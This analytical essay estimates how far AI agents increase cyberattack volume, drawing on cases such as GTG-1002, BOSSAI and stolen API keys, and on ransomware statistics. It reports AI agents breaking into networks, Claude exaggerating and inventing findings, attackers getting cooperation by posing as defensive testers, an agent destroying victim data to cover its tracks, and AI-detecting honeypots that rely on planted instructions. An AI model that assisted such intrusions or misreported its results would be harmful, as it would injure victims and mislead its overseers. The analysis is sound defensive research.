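Some attackers don't pay for the AI they use. Programs usually reach a commercial model with an *API key*, a secret code that identifies the customer to bill, so an attacker who steals a key can run agents at that customer's expense. Anthropic reports that suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money to keep it private, took API keys during several break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, which they compromised.

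An attacker can also copy a whole agent. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes an attacker who was using a copy of Claude stolen from a software developer and had other stolen copies in storage. If a copy is still logged in to its owner's account, the owner pays for the attacker's use.

A stolen key saves little money for an attacker who uses a cheap model. NorForge's attacker would have saved at most $5,000. But some of AISI's test runs with Claude Opus cost about $85 each, and 1,200 of those would cost $102,000. A stolen key with a $1,000 spending limit would cover about 240 attempts at $4.20 each, or 11 at $85.

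Stolen access can also make an unprofitable attack profitable. Suppose an attempt uses $85 of computing and brings in $40 on average. An attacker who paid for the computing would lose money. One with a stolen key makes $40, less the value of their own time, while the key's owner loses $85. Cost estimates based on token prices, such as NorForge's $5,000, are therefore an upper limit on what the attacker paid for the tokens.

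A stolen key stops working when its owner notices the bill or the provider cancels it, so the attacker needs a supply of keys. Attackers can get them through break-ins, as the ShinyHunters members did. AI companies are likely to hold many keys, which may be another reason to target them. mbgsec, a security researcher's blog, also reports that attackers search the internet for exposed AI systems.

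### The missing count of failures

Investigators usually learn of a campaign because a victim notices a break-in or the attacker leaves a server exposed. They may never learn of an attacker who tries 1,000 companies and gets into none. Suppose two attackers each make 1,000 attempts, and one succeeds 80 times while the other never succeeds. If investigators find only the first attacker, they will record a success rate of 8%, although the rate for both attackers together is 4%.

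Amazon's count of 600 firewalls leaves out failed attempts. The success rate would be one in ten if the attacker tried 6,000 devices, but one in a thousand if the attacker tried 600,000. The missing failures don't affect a count of the harm, because the number of victims is the same in both cases, but they make it hard to tell whether the attacker did well because of many attempts or a high success rate per attempt.

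Cairn's panels are more useful here because they list failed projects as well as successful ones. Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag*, citing Quartz, reports that the AI hacking tools NorForge followed typically succeeded about 10% of the time, close to the 8% in its largest case. But open panels belong to careless attackers, and careful ones may do better or worse. Snorre saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the panels and assumed that state hackers would know how to secure theirs. Unit 42's case suggests that state hackers do use Cairn, and the panel in that case had a login page.

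Anthropic warns that its report covers the most notable and novel cases of misuse it has found, not typical ones. The same is probably true of the campaigns that security companies choose to write about.

### What counts as a breach

A "breach" in these reports can mean anything from a foothold on one minor website to control of a whole network. In the PaperCut case, the attacker ran commands on 440 servers, collected credentials on 280 of them, and took control of 12 organisations' networks. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* counts 48 "systems" that one operator reached in 66 operations over sixteen days, but several systems can belong to one organisation.

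Reuters couldn't establish how much data, if any, NorForge's attacker took. Farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Home appliance maker SharkNinja said the attacker had reached a separate site that held only product support information. If one in ten of the 100 breaches was useful to the attacker, each useful one cost $500 rather than $50.

Sela has evidence of more serious harm. Gambit found at least 600,000 unexpired card numbers from two companies, and card-stealing code on five companies' websites. In one case, an agent destroyed the victim's data while covering its tracks.

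Some recorded successes may not have happened, because agents can report a success by mistake. Only 55% to 82% of ARTEMIS's reports were valid. If the same share of the 100 breaches in NorForge's case were real, there would be 55 to 82 of them, and each would have cost about $60 to $90. Gambit also relied partly on the agents' own claims, but it checked a substantial part of them against stolen data on the server and malicious code on live websites.

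The investigators also have something to sell, which gives them reason to prefer the larger of two defensible numbers. Gambit's report advises companies to buy security tools that match the speed of AI, and GreyNoise's page advertises its own service. However, Reuters independently reviewed the Cairn records and contacted the victims. Two small businesses confirmed that the attacker had compromised them, and three large ones acknowledged an incident or said they were investigating. Most of the others did not reply.

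### What would have happened without AI

A large number of victims is not enough to show that AI increased the number, because criminals were attacking huge numbers of computers long before they had AI agents. In 2017 the WannaCry worm spread to computers in well over a hundred countries within days. Anthropic notes that opportunistic hackers already scanned the internet for unpatched systems, although it thinks AI has made such crime larger and more severe.

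The attacks on online shops are the best evidence that AI let one attacker run more attacks at once, because the agents had to find a separate way into each shop. If every attempt took 23 hours, the agents worked for 27,600 hours, which is almost 14 years of full-time work for one person. A skilled intruder would have needed less time because they would have given up on many sites sooner. But even at four hours per site, one person working 40 hours a week could have tried only 30 sites in three weeks. At the agents' success rate, that person would have breached two or three sites, compared with the agents' 100.

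The attacker could have used an ordinary scanner, which checks many sites for flaws that are already public. In the JadeProx case that The Hacker News covered, the hackers ran one on 14,653 web addresses linked to education in Hong Kong and found 13 distinct flaws. That is about one flaw per 1,100 addresses, while NorForge's attacker breached one site in 12. The comparison is loose because the scanner checked only for the most serious flaws, one flaw can affect several addresses, and finding a flaw is not the same as breaking in. A scanner can make up for a low success rate by checking another 100,000 addresses with almost no extra effort. But the number of working shops with heavy traffic is limited, so an attacker who wants those can't keep adding addresses. The agents therefore mainly raised the number of attempts compared with a person, and probably raised the success rate compared with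 a scanner.

AI may have mattered less in the PaperCut case. Once an attacker has a working method for one flaw, an ordinary program can use it on every vulnerable server, and GreyNoise's timeline shows the attacker building such a program before the main attack. AI's clearest contribution was speed, because the attacker had a working method within hours. If the attacker had needed another week without AI, and half of the 395 organisations had installed the fix by then, there would still have been about 200 victims, unless other attackers had broken into their servers first.

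The FortiGate campaign relied even less on new methods, since trying common passwords on exposed login pages is an old technique that needs no AI. Moses claims that AI helped an *unsophisticated* attacker do it at scale. If so, the campaign is evidence that AI brings in new attackers, which raises volume uplift, but it provides little evidence of how much time AI saves someone who could already have done the job.

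GTG-50020 targeted thirty companies in four days. One person working eight hours a day would have had about an hour for each company, which is enough time to run a scanner and look at the results but not to study an unfamiliar network.

The spying campaign can perhaps be compared with that of a state-backed group that Unit 42 calls TGR-STA-1030. The Hacker News' *Asian State-Backed Group TGR-STA-1030 Breaches 70 Government, Infrastructure Entities* (2026) reports that the group used phishing emails and publicly known flaws to break into at least 70 organisations in 37 countries in about a year, or about 1.3 a week. The spies who used Cairn attacked all 19 of their targets within two weeks. If their 10 break-ins also fell within those two weeks, they breached about five organisations a week, nearly four times TGR-STA-1030's average. But this compares a short burst with a year's average, and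 TGR-STA-1030 may have had bursts of its own. Showing a throughput gain from AI would also require comparing breaches per person. Unit 42 thinks one operator or a small team ran the Cairn campaign, but the size of TGR-STA-1030 is unknown, as is whether it used AI.

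## One operator running several operations at once

A spy who wants files from thirty particular organisations has to keep track of each one, decide how far to go and read what comes back, whereas an attacker who tries 1,200 online shops can ignore most of the failures. How many spying operations one person can run at once depends on how much of the spy's work AI can do.

The number of agents is a poor measure of how many operations an attacker is running. In July 2026 hackers used up to eight agents in parallel over four days to attack Taiwanese government systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI…*, which relays findings by the Israeli security company Dream. Those agents all worked on one government's systems, so they count as a single operation. The number of targets grew only later, when the attackers turned to others, including at least seven energy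 companies.

### GTG-1002 and its thirty targets

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

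An operator started each operation by entering a target. Claude then divided the work among agents, which examined several targets in parallel and kept separate records for each. The records lasted for days, so operators could hand an operation to a colleague or resume it themselves without working out where it had stopped. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort.

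People decided when to go from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen logins to reach more systems, and which data to take. Anthropic's shorter summary for general readers put the number of critical decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign. The full report gives times for two stages:

| Stage | Claude's time | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
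| Taking data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

Together, the two stages need 7 to 30 minutes of a person's attention over roughly 3 to 10 hours. At that rate, someone who did nothing else could run 21 to 27 operations at once, as long as no two needed attention at the same time. But these times don't include choosing the targets, building the system that coordinated the agents or using the stolen files.

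Estimates of the time AI saves may also leave out much of the time spent checking its work. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported logins that didn't work, and some discoveries it presented as important were public information. The operators therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If each operation produced 20 claims and each took a person 15 minutes to check, checking would take five hours per target. For 30 targets, that is 150 hours, or nearly four weeks of full-time work.

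Skipping the checks can also waste time. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, by the security company Hunt.io, describes a campaign against Asian governments and universities. The agents' records listed one attack as successful without any evidence. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, yet agents kept receiving tasks based on the false record. An operator who had looked into the first few failures could have put those agents to work on something else.

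### Reasons to doubt the GTG-1002 figures

Anthropic based its estimate on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. It can see only what people do with Claude, so it would have had no direct record of time an operator spent planning, testing a login by hand or reading stolen files. The estimate of 10–20% could therefore be too low, especially if people did check everything.

Outsiders have little to check the figures against. Anthropic didn't name the victims, and the report doesn't list technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other companies could look for in their own records. Anthropic's September 2026 report does give such traces for several later cases. MITRE ATT&CK has an entry on GTG-1002, but it cites the same source for every technique, so it doesn't independently confirm the case. MITRE also describes the group more cautiously, as having a "likely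 China nexus".

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see the case, since it sells Claude for defence and argues in the same report that defenders need such models. But the report also contains unflattering material, as it describes customers misusing Claude for espionage and Claude giving them false results. Other companies have since found campaigns with a similar division of labour, which makes the general account more believable but doesn't confirm the percentages.

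### Why a share of tasks is not a share of hours

If the 10–20% done by people were a share of the hours the attacks would have taken without AI, Amdahl's law would limit the throughput gain to five- to tenfold. Attacking its 30 targets would then have taken the group at least as long as attacking three to six without AI.

A given share of the tasks can take up almost any share of the hours. Suppose an intrusion consists of 100 tasks, and AI does 90 of them. If those 90 are quick checks that would take a person 10 minutes each, AI saves 15 hours. If the other ten are difficult decisions that take five hours each, the person still has 50 hours of work. AI has done 90% of the tasks but saved only 23% of the hours, so the attacker can run at most 1.3 times as many intrusions in the same time.

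Now suppose that each of the 90 tasks would take a person an hour, while the other ten are approvals that take 10 minutes each. AI then takes over 98% of the work, measured in hours, and the ceiling is 55. Anthropic's two examples look more like this second case, because the operator's part took only minutes. But Anthropic doesn't estimate how long a skilled person would have taken to do Claude's part, which is needed to calculate the gain.

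Requests are an even worse measure than tasks. GTG-1002's system made several requests per second at its peak, and a person wouldn't have bothered with many of them.

A ransomware gang called Aur0ra used AI in a less automated way. Business Standard's *Russian-speaking cybercriminals hacked 7 firms using SpaceX's Cursor AI*, a Reuters story, describes 28 chat sessions from April and May 2026 in which one or more hackers gave the coding agent Cursor short commands and read its replies. Eyal Sela of Gambit Security, which found the chat logs, thought the agent "probably" made the hackers 30–50% faster. This is one investigator's impression, but it is close to the 1.4-fold speed-up among technical participants in the RAND trial. A person who has to read each reply before giving the next command can't run a second operation without neglecting the first.

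### Work that continues while its owners are away

An agent that works unattended can run around the clock, so in a year it can work more than four times as many hours as a person.

A Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 set up much of its work to run in parallel. Its operators probably lived in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates. The group targeted about fifty organisations, including companies and government agencies in several regions. Its separate lines of work were breaking into networks, examining foreign governments' systems, looking for flaws in security products, writing malware and collecting intelligence. The group shared tools across them and kept lasting records, and the research and intelligence collection continued while the operators were away.

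The research suited unattended work because the agents could test an attack on a copy of the product in the group's own lab. If the attack failed, they changed it and tried again, without alerting a victim or asking a person whether it had worked. The research resembles tasks with clear tests of correctness, which Liang expects people to automate quickly. One line of research produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

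Thirteen of the group's agents ran on a schedule, downloading publicly available material such as military publications and contract notices. This material is useful to an intelligence service, but downloading it does not count as an attempted break-in.

The operators mainly developed the system, read its output and joined in when a break-in was under way. The automated work covered organisations around the world, but the operators did hands-on work only against victims in China, who may have interested them more or been easier for them to understand. People were therefore actively pursuing only some of the group's fifty targets. Anthropic describes successful access to an education company and a retailer, and the theft of citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

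Another group, GTG-20006, used AI to keep its malware from being detected. Anthropic links the group to Russian espionage and counted more than 20 organisations among its targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products could detect the malware and, if one did, modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected again. People stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

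Operations that share a tool can all stop at once when defenders learn to recognise it. Suppose that happens six times a year. If each rebuild takes two weeks, the attacker loses 12 weeks and can work for 40. If agents rebuild the tool in a day, the attacker loses six days and can work for about 51 weeks. That gives every operation that depends on the tool 28% more time, even if no single step of an attack gets faster. Anthropic doesn't report how long GTG-20006's rebuilds took, and says only that attackers could "at least in theory" adapt faster than defenders can respond.

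### Twelve agents with one person between them

In November 2026 the security company Acronis (2026) reported that a single operator had run cyberattacks using a system of AI agents, which Acronis calls BOSSAI. According to Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks*, the system had twelve agents and targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including emergency services, banks and universities. Acronis confirmed only some breaches. In Thailand, for example, the agents found targets at 45 universities and took data from three.

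Some agents wrote code, some scanned websites and others carried out attacks. They didn't communicate with one another, so the operator had to coordinate their work. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) adds that the operator did this through the chat apps WeChat and LINE, and could use them to assign tasks, monitor agents and direct several operations at once. Reusable instructions carried procedures and details about targets from one campaign to the next. Several tools ran without requiring approval.

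The time an operator spends on each agent limits how many agents they can run. If each agent works for two hours and then waits while the operator spends 10 minutes reading the result and assigning a new task, each cycle lasts 130 minutes. One operator can therefore keep at most 13 agents busy, and adding a fourteenth would only make the agents wait longer.

Faster agents wouldn't increase the operator's output. If an agent finished in one hour instead of two, the cycle would last 70 minutes and the operator could keep only seven agents busy, still handling six tasks an hour. To get more done, the operator would have to spend less time on each result, give the agents longer tasks or let them pass work to each other. GTG-1002's system used the last approach, with Claude assigning tasks to other agents and combining their results.

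Acronis's researchers concluded that one person can now run a campaign that used to need a full team. The variety of work in BOSSAI, which they found on a badly configured server, makes this plausible. But they can't tell from what they recovered how many people the same campaign would have needed without AI. The agents also made many mistakes, so some of their activity was probably wasted.

### Five campaigns that did not all coincide

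The number of campaigns a group has run can also give a misleading impression of how many it ran at once. SC Media's *AI helps Russian speaking GreyVibe run five parallel attack chains* quotes an executive at another company who said that GreyVibe, which attacked Ukrainian targets, "sustained five parallel, regionally tailored campaigns".

WithSecure (2026), the security company that discovered GreyVibe, gives a more modest account. The group began spear-phishing, which means sending emails written for particular recipients, in August 2025 and did so in at least six waves. It also ran a persistent campaign using fake adult-club websites, but tried fake security checks on websites only briefly, in early October. WithSecure lists the remaining two campaigns as associated activity. One used fake charities and appeared in March and April 2026, and the other was a small set of files whose intended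 victims are unclear. Some of these campaigns overlapped, but the October experiment had apparently ended months before the fake charities appeared.

GreyVibe used AI to make images and websites, write malware and generate commands to run on victims' machines. WithSecure thinks this helped the group work faster and make up for limited skill. But the operators' activity on victims' machines followed Moscow working hours, which suggests that people were still doing that work. AI probably did more to shorten the preparation for each campaign than to increase the number of campaigns that could run unsupervised.

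A lack of checking also exposed the group. Flaws in one piece of malware, which the group had probably written with AI, let WithSecure observe its activity for an extended period. An error like this can expose every operation that uses the same malware.

### Who made the decisions

The table compares what people did in each case. A dash means that the investigators gave no clear account.

| Case | Choosing targets | Approving steps | Checking results | Handling stolen data |
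|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | People | People, at the main stages | People | AI sorted it and people decided what to take |
| GTG-10007 | People set the scope and agents added targets | People joined in during break-ins | Agents tested attacks in a lab and people read the output | AI copied it out |
| GTG-20006 | People, one at a time | People directed work inside networks, but some scheduled jobs ran alone | Agents checked whether the malware was detectable | AI extracted and sorted it |
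| GreyVibe | — | People issued commands, some of them written by AI | — | Scripts copied it on people's orders |
| BOSSAI | The operator assigned tasks | Several tools needed no approval | The operator monitored the agents | — |

The Taiwanese case was similar, despite headlines about full autonomy. Taiwan's digital ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*. In the same article, security researcher Cris Thomas pointed out that somebody had to choose whom to attack. SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI assisted cyberattack on government systems* reports that many other specialists did not call the attack fully autonomous either. ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* describes a ransomware attack on British schools in which a person apparently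 set the objectives while an agent carried them out and retried whatever failed.

These jobs limit an attacker in different ways. Choosing a target may take minutes, and a person can choose a hundred at once from a list. Checking takes longer when agents report more findings. Work on stolen data grows with the number of successes, so an attacker who succeeds more often also has more to do. The average number of human hours per attempt is

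c + p × h

where c is the time spent choosing, approving and checking, p is the success rate, and h is the time spent on each success afterwards.

Suppose c is one hour and h is 20 hours. At a 5% success rate, an attempt takes two hours on average, so an operator with 2,000 hours can make 1,000 attempts and expect 50 successes. If a better model raises the success rate to 20%, the average rises to five hours, and the operator can make only 400 attempts but expect 80 successes. Quadrupling p increases successes by just 60%, because the operator now spends most of the year dealing with victims.

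An attacker can avoid this by leaving some successes unused, as the PaperCut attacker did for days at a time, or by passing them to someone else. GTG-1002 appears to have handed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted. That freed its operators for new targets, but the campaign's thirty targets therefore don't measure how many one person can manage.

AI can also reduce h. A suspected member of ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the attacker copied login sessions for more than 40 organisations, and Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work. But some stolen material still takes time to use. GTG-20006 spent several days figuring out how a stolen drone vision system worked.

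### Orchestration and the number of techniques

Investigators used to treat a wide range of techniques as a sign of a capable, well-funded attacker. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein tested this on 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match the users' activity to MITRE ATT&CK's list of techniques. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the actor posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm.

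An actor's risk score had little to do with how many techniques it used. The correlation was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in risk. The median actor used 16 techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 and scored the maximum of 100, while several low-risk actors used more than 30. Guru and colleagues concluded that GTG-1002 stood out for its orchestration, meaning that it had arranged for AI to link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next.

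The evidence that the number of techniques is a poor guide is stronger than the evidence that orchestration is a good one. MITRE ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so it could not be counted across the 832 accounts, and the evidence for it relies heavily on one prominent case. The score also includes the model's contribution, so an attacker who hands more of the work to AI may score higher partly by definition. Access to an agent was not enough to set an attacker apart, since 80% of the actors used Claude Code.

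The study also suggests that operations like GTG-1002 were unusual. About 69% of the accounts used AI to develop tools or other capabilities, but only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Most of the attackers saved time on preparation but still had to run each break-in themselves. The 54 accounts averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second, although Guru and colleagues note that better detection may explain some of the rise.

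### When the provider closes the account

An attacker who runs thirty operations through one AI company can lose all of them at once. GTG-1002's operators got Claude to cooperate by pretending to do defensive testing, but their sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it identified them.

Running more operations from one account makes an attacker more likely to lose it. If each operation has a 3% chance of attracting the provider's attention and getting the account shut down, and the chances are independent, an attacker running thirty operations has a 60% chance of losing the account. Separate accounts would limit the damage only if the provider couldn't connect them, and Anthropic's investigation of GTG-1002 shows that a provider sometimes can.

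Closing an account doesn't necessarily end the campaign. GTG-1002's agents recorded what they had found and how far each attack had progressed. An attacker who keeps such records could give them to another company's model and continue. Since Anthropic can see only how Claude is used, it may never find out whether a banned attacker has done so.

Attackers can also get around a ban by using stolen API keys, because the traffic appears to the provider to come from the key's owner. In spring 2026 a single French-speaking activist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist switched among several keys and mixed the attack traffic with that of the keys' owners. Losing one key would have barely slowed the activist as long as others still worked. The campaign got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations on its target list.

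Cybernews reports that commercial models helped BOSSAI's operator build the system but repeatedly refused to find or exploit weaknesses. Some Chinese open-weight models refused as well. The operator turned to open-weight models running on rented hardware. No AI company could switch these models off, but they were less capable and made more mistakes.

Those mistakes take up the operator's time. In the earlier calculation, an operator who needs 10 minutes per result can keep 13 agents busy. If a weaker model's results take 20 minutes to check, the operator can keep only seven busy. The attacker no longer risks losing every operation at once but can run only about half as many. This disadvantage may not last, because the better open-weight model in AISI's tests was only months behind the leading closed ones.

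## Whether attacks and losses have risen across the population

If AI lets many attackers attack more targets, the extra victims should eventually appear in the counts that governments and companies publish. The figures for 2025 are mixed. Ransomware gangs claimed 50% more victims than in 2024, but their total income hardly changed, and fewer British businesses reported a ransomware attack. Most of these counts end in 2025, before the large campaigns against online shops and PaperCut's customers.

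### More ransomware victims, but little more money

Researchers count the victims named on leak sites, where many ransomware gangs threaten to publish stolen data. Figures for ransom payments often come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. According to SANS, a security training organisation, Chainalysis collects the addresses of gangs' digital wallets from ransom notes, dark web posts and firms that help victims. Its totals therefore leave out payments to wallets that nobody has linked to a gang. Chainalysis also sells tracing services, which gives it a reason to present falling payments as a success.

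The table combines Chainalysis figures from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* and The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed victims (2024 = 100) | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Share of victims who paid | 63.8% | 28.8% | −55% |
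| Total payments | $892 million | $820 million | −8% |
| Median payment | $12,738 | $59,556 | +368% |

The 8% fall in payments may not be real. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million and raised it to $892 million as it identified more payments. It expects the 2025 total to grow to about $900 million in the same way. The first estimate for 2025 was 1% higher than the first estimate for 2024.

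If the payment shares apply to the claimed victims, about a third fewer victims paid in 2025 than in 2024 (43 for every 64), and the average payment must have risen by about 36% to produce the 2025 total. The median payment rose far more than the average, which suggests that many of the smallest payments disappeared.

### Why the two series might diverge

If attacks take less time, gangs should target more small victims, who can't pay large ransoms. The number of victims could then rise without total payments rising. But the median payment would fall, and it actually rose almost fivefold. Smaller victims could still explain part of the gap if most of them refuse to pay, because the median includes only victims who pay.

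Chainalysis thinks victims refuse to pay more often because they respond better to incidents and face closer scrutiny from regulators. SANS's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less?* points out that refusals can also inflate the count of victims, because a gang may post a victim's name only after the victim declines to pay. If gangs posted everyone who refused and nobody who paid, the fall in the payment share would raise the number of posts from 36 to 71 per 100 attacks. Posts would then nearly double if the number of attacks stayed the same, and a rise of only 50% in posts would mean that attacks had fallen by about a quarter.

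The gangs write these posts themselves, so some of the growth may also be exaggeration. A gang that wants to frighten its next victim can name an old victim again or name a company it never breached.

A lower success rate per attempt is harder to check, because leak sites leave out attacks that fail at the start. *State of Ransomware 2026*, a survey by the security company Sophos, found that 56% of attacks encrypted data, up from 50% a year earlier, which is evidence against a falling success rate, at least at this stage of an attack. It also found that 48% of victims with encrypted data paid, close to the four-year average of about half. If no other victims paid, 27% of all attacks ended in a payment, compared with about 25% the year before. The 27% is near Chainalysis's figure for 2025, but the survey shows no sign of the collapse in payments that Chainalysis reports.

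Growth in claimed victims had slowed by early 2026. According to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026*, gangs other than Cl0p posted 1,995 victims in the first quarter, 5.3% more than a year earlier. Check Point excluded Cl0p because the gang had claimed about 390 victims in a single burst in early 2025 by exploiting flaws in software from one company, Cleo. Including Cl0p makes the total appear to fall, because that burst was larger than the year's growth among the other gangs.

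US ransomware incidents and payments fluctuated before attackers had capable AI agents. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, counts incidents that financial institutions report to it. Its figures imply 1,206 incidents in 2022, 1,512 in 2023 and 1,476 in 2024. Payments rose 77% in 2023, to about $1.1 billion.

### Official counts of incidents and losses

Surveys of whole populations don't rely on what gangs claim. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), asked businesses about the previous 12 months in interviews between August and December 2025.

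| Share of UK businesses reporting | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack | 50% | 43% | 43% |
| Any cybercrime | 22% | 20% | 19% |
| A cybercrime other than phishing | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| A ransomware attack | 3% | 3% | 1% |

None of these shares rose over the period. Attempts could still have risen, because a business that receives ten phishing emails counts the same as one that receives ten thousand. In longer interviews, some businesses said phishing had become easier for attackers and that they thought attacks had increased. But the median victim of cybercrime experienced three crimes in the year, down from four in the previous survey, so the survey doesn't clearly show a rise in repeat attacks on the same businesses either.

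The survey also leaves out attacks that businesses never noticed or didn't want to report. If AI helps intruders stay hidden, the number of reported attacks could fall while the real number rises.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints from people and companies in 2025, about 20 times the 49,711 it received in 2001 (FBI, 2026). Much of that growth came long before attackers could use AI agents. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* lists 859,532 complaints for 2024, so complaints rose 17% in 2025. Reported losses rose 26%, to $20.9 billion, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

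Fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending money without necessarily breaking into anything, made up 85% of those losses. Losses from investment fraud grew from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion, according to figures that Security Point Break (2026) took from the FBI's report. That increase is about half of the overall rise.

Break-ins are a much smaller part of the FBI's figures. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) reports 3,727 data breach complaints in 2023, 3,204 in 2024 and nearly 4,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure is almost 25% above 2024 but only about 7% above 2023, so the apparent growth depends heavily on the starting year. Data breaches cost victims more than $435 million in 2025.

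The FBI received over 3,600 ransomware complaints with $32 million in reported losses, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). That is about 4% of the $820 million in ransoms that Chainalysis traced worldwide. American victims surely paid a larger share than that, so the FBI probably hears about only a small part of the damage.

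The FBI's 2025 report was its first with a section on AI, so it has no earlier figures for comparison. It attributes 22,364 complaints and almost $893 million in losses to AI-related scams, or about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. Victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI. Because the figures cover scams, they also give little information about AI's effect on break-ins.

### How soon attackers exploit new flaws

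In 2025 the NCSC said attackers were exploiting flaws within days of their disclosure. By July 2026, Jones thought exploitation often started before a flaw had an official identifier or a public warning (*Security After Signatures*, 2026). Jones works for Darktrace, which sells tools for detecting previously unseen attacks, and so benefits if customers believe this.

A shorter delay is weak evidence that each attacker has become faster, because the delay ends when the first attacker succeeds. Suppose each attacker takes 40 days on average to exploit a flaw and is equally likely to succeed at any moment. With ten independent attackers, the first success comes after four days on average. With twenty, it comes after two, even though no attacker works any faster.

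Attacks that exploit a flaw before it is disclosed further complicate the measure. An attacker who found the flaw independently did not have to act before the company fixed it. If such cases become more common, the average delay falls, but this may be because more people are finding new flaws, with or without AI.

### Decoys that look for AI agents

A more direct way to measure attackers' use of AI is to set up a *honeypot*, a decoy system built only to attract attackers. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one from the research organisation Palisade Research. It posed as a vulnerable server at ten internet addresses and hid instructions for language models in its messages. An AI agent might follow these instructions, which an ordinary attack program would ignore. A person might follow them too, so the researchers also measured response times. Their own test agents typically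 replied within 1.7 seconds.

In about three months, the decoy recorded 8,130,731 interactions, of which the researchers flagged eight as possible AI agents. One flagged visitor often took more than ten seconds between commands and was probably a person. The researchers did not measure an error rate in real traffic, and with this many interactions, a false alarm rate of one in a million would be enough to produce all eight detections.

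By December 2025, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard listed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 possible agents, three of which had also passed the timing test. The rate of possible agents had fallen from about 1.0 to 0.8 per million interactions. Fourteen detections are too few to establish a trend, especially since they came from only seven internet addresses.

These rates are per interaction, so the share of attackers who use AI could be higher than one in a million. A simple program can try passwords all day, and one address accounted for 156,368 interactions. If an attacker used AI to write such a program and then ran it without AI, its traffic would also look ordinary.

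A web decoy described in daily.dev's *Catching AI Red Teamers in the Wild Using Reverse Prompt Injection* caught one apparent AI agent within hours. The visitor sent 58 requests in 19 minutes, switched between several tools and changed strategy partway through. This evidence is more detailed, but one visitor can't show how common such visitors are.

Hidden instructions have become less useful since Palisade began its work. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, found them unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5. The instructions may also reveal to these models that the system is a decoy. The researchers instead built decoys that offer fake passwords and keys, but only after a visitor names its AI model and writes a work record. If the visitor gives no name or an obviously false one, a program guesses the model from its writing style.

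On two of these decoys, the method picked the right model out of 15 in 90–92% of controlled runs. That figure measures how well it tells AI models apart, not how well it tells an AI from a person or an ordinary program. Attackers can also resist the method. When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to give a false name, the combined method's accuracy fell from 95% to 8%, because it accepted any plausible name. Classifying by writing style alone still identified the model 77% of the time.

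Agents can avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent recognised 97% of common decoys when given a list of telltale signs, and 19% without the list. Decoys may therefore detect fewer agents as the agents improve, even if real attacks become more frequent.

### More attackers or more attacks by each one

A rise in victims can come from new attackers, existing ones working faster, or both. Check Point counted 51 active ransomware groups in the first quarter of 2024 and 85 in the third quarter of 2025. Over that period, the ten largest groups' share of victims fell from 68% to 57%, which fits new groups entering better than established ones speeding up.

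The trend had reversed by the first quarter of 2026, when the top ten groups had 71.1% of victims, or at least 142 victims each on average. If the total number of victims had stayed the same, a rise in their share from 57% to 71.1% would mean 25% more victims per large group. That increase could come from attackers changing gangs rather than working faster. Gangs often let outside partners use their software for a cut of the ransom, so when a small gang closes and its partners join a large one, the large gang gains their victims.

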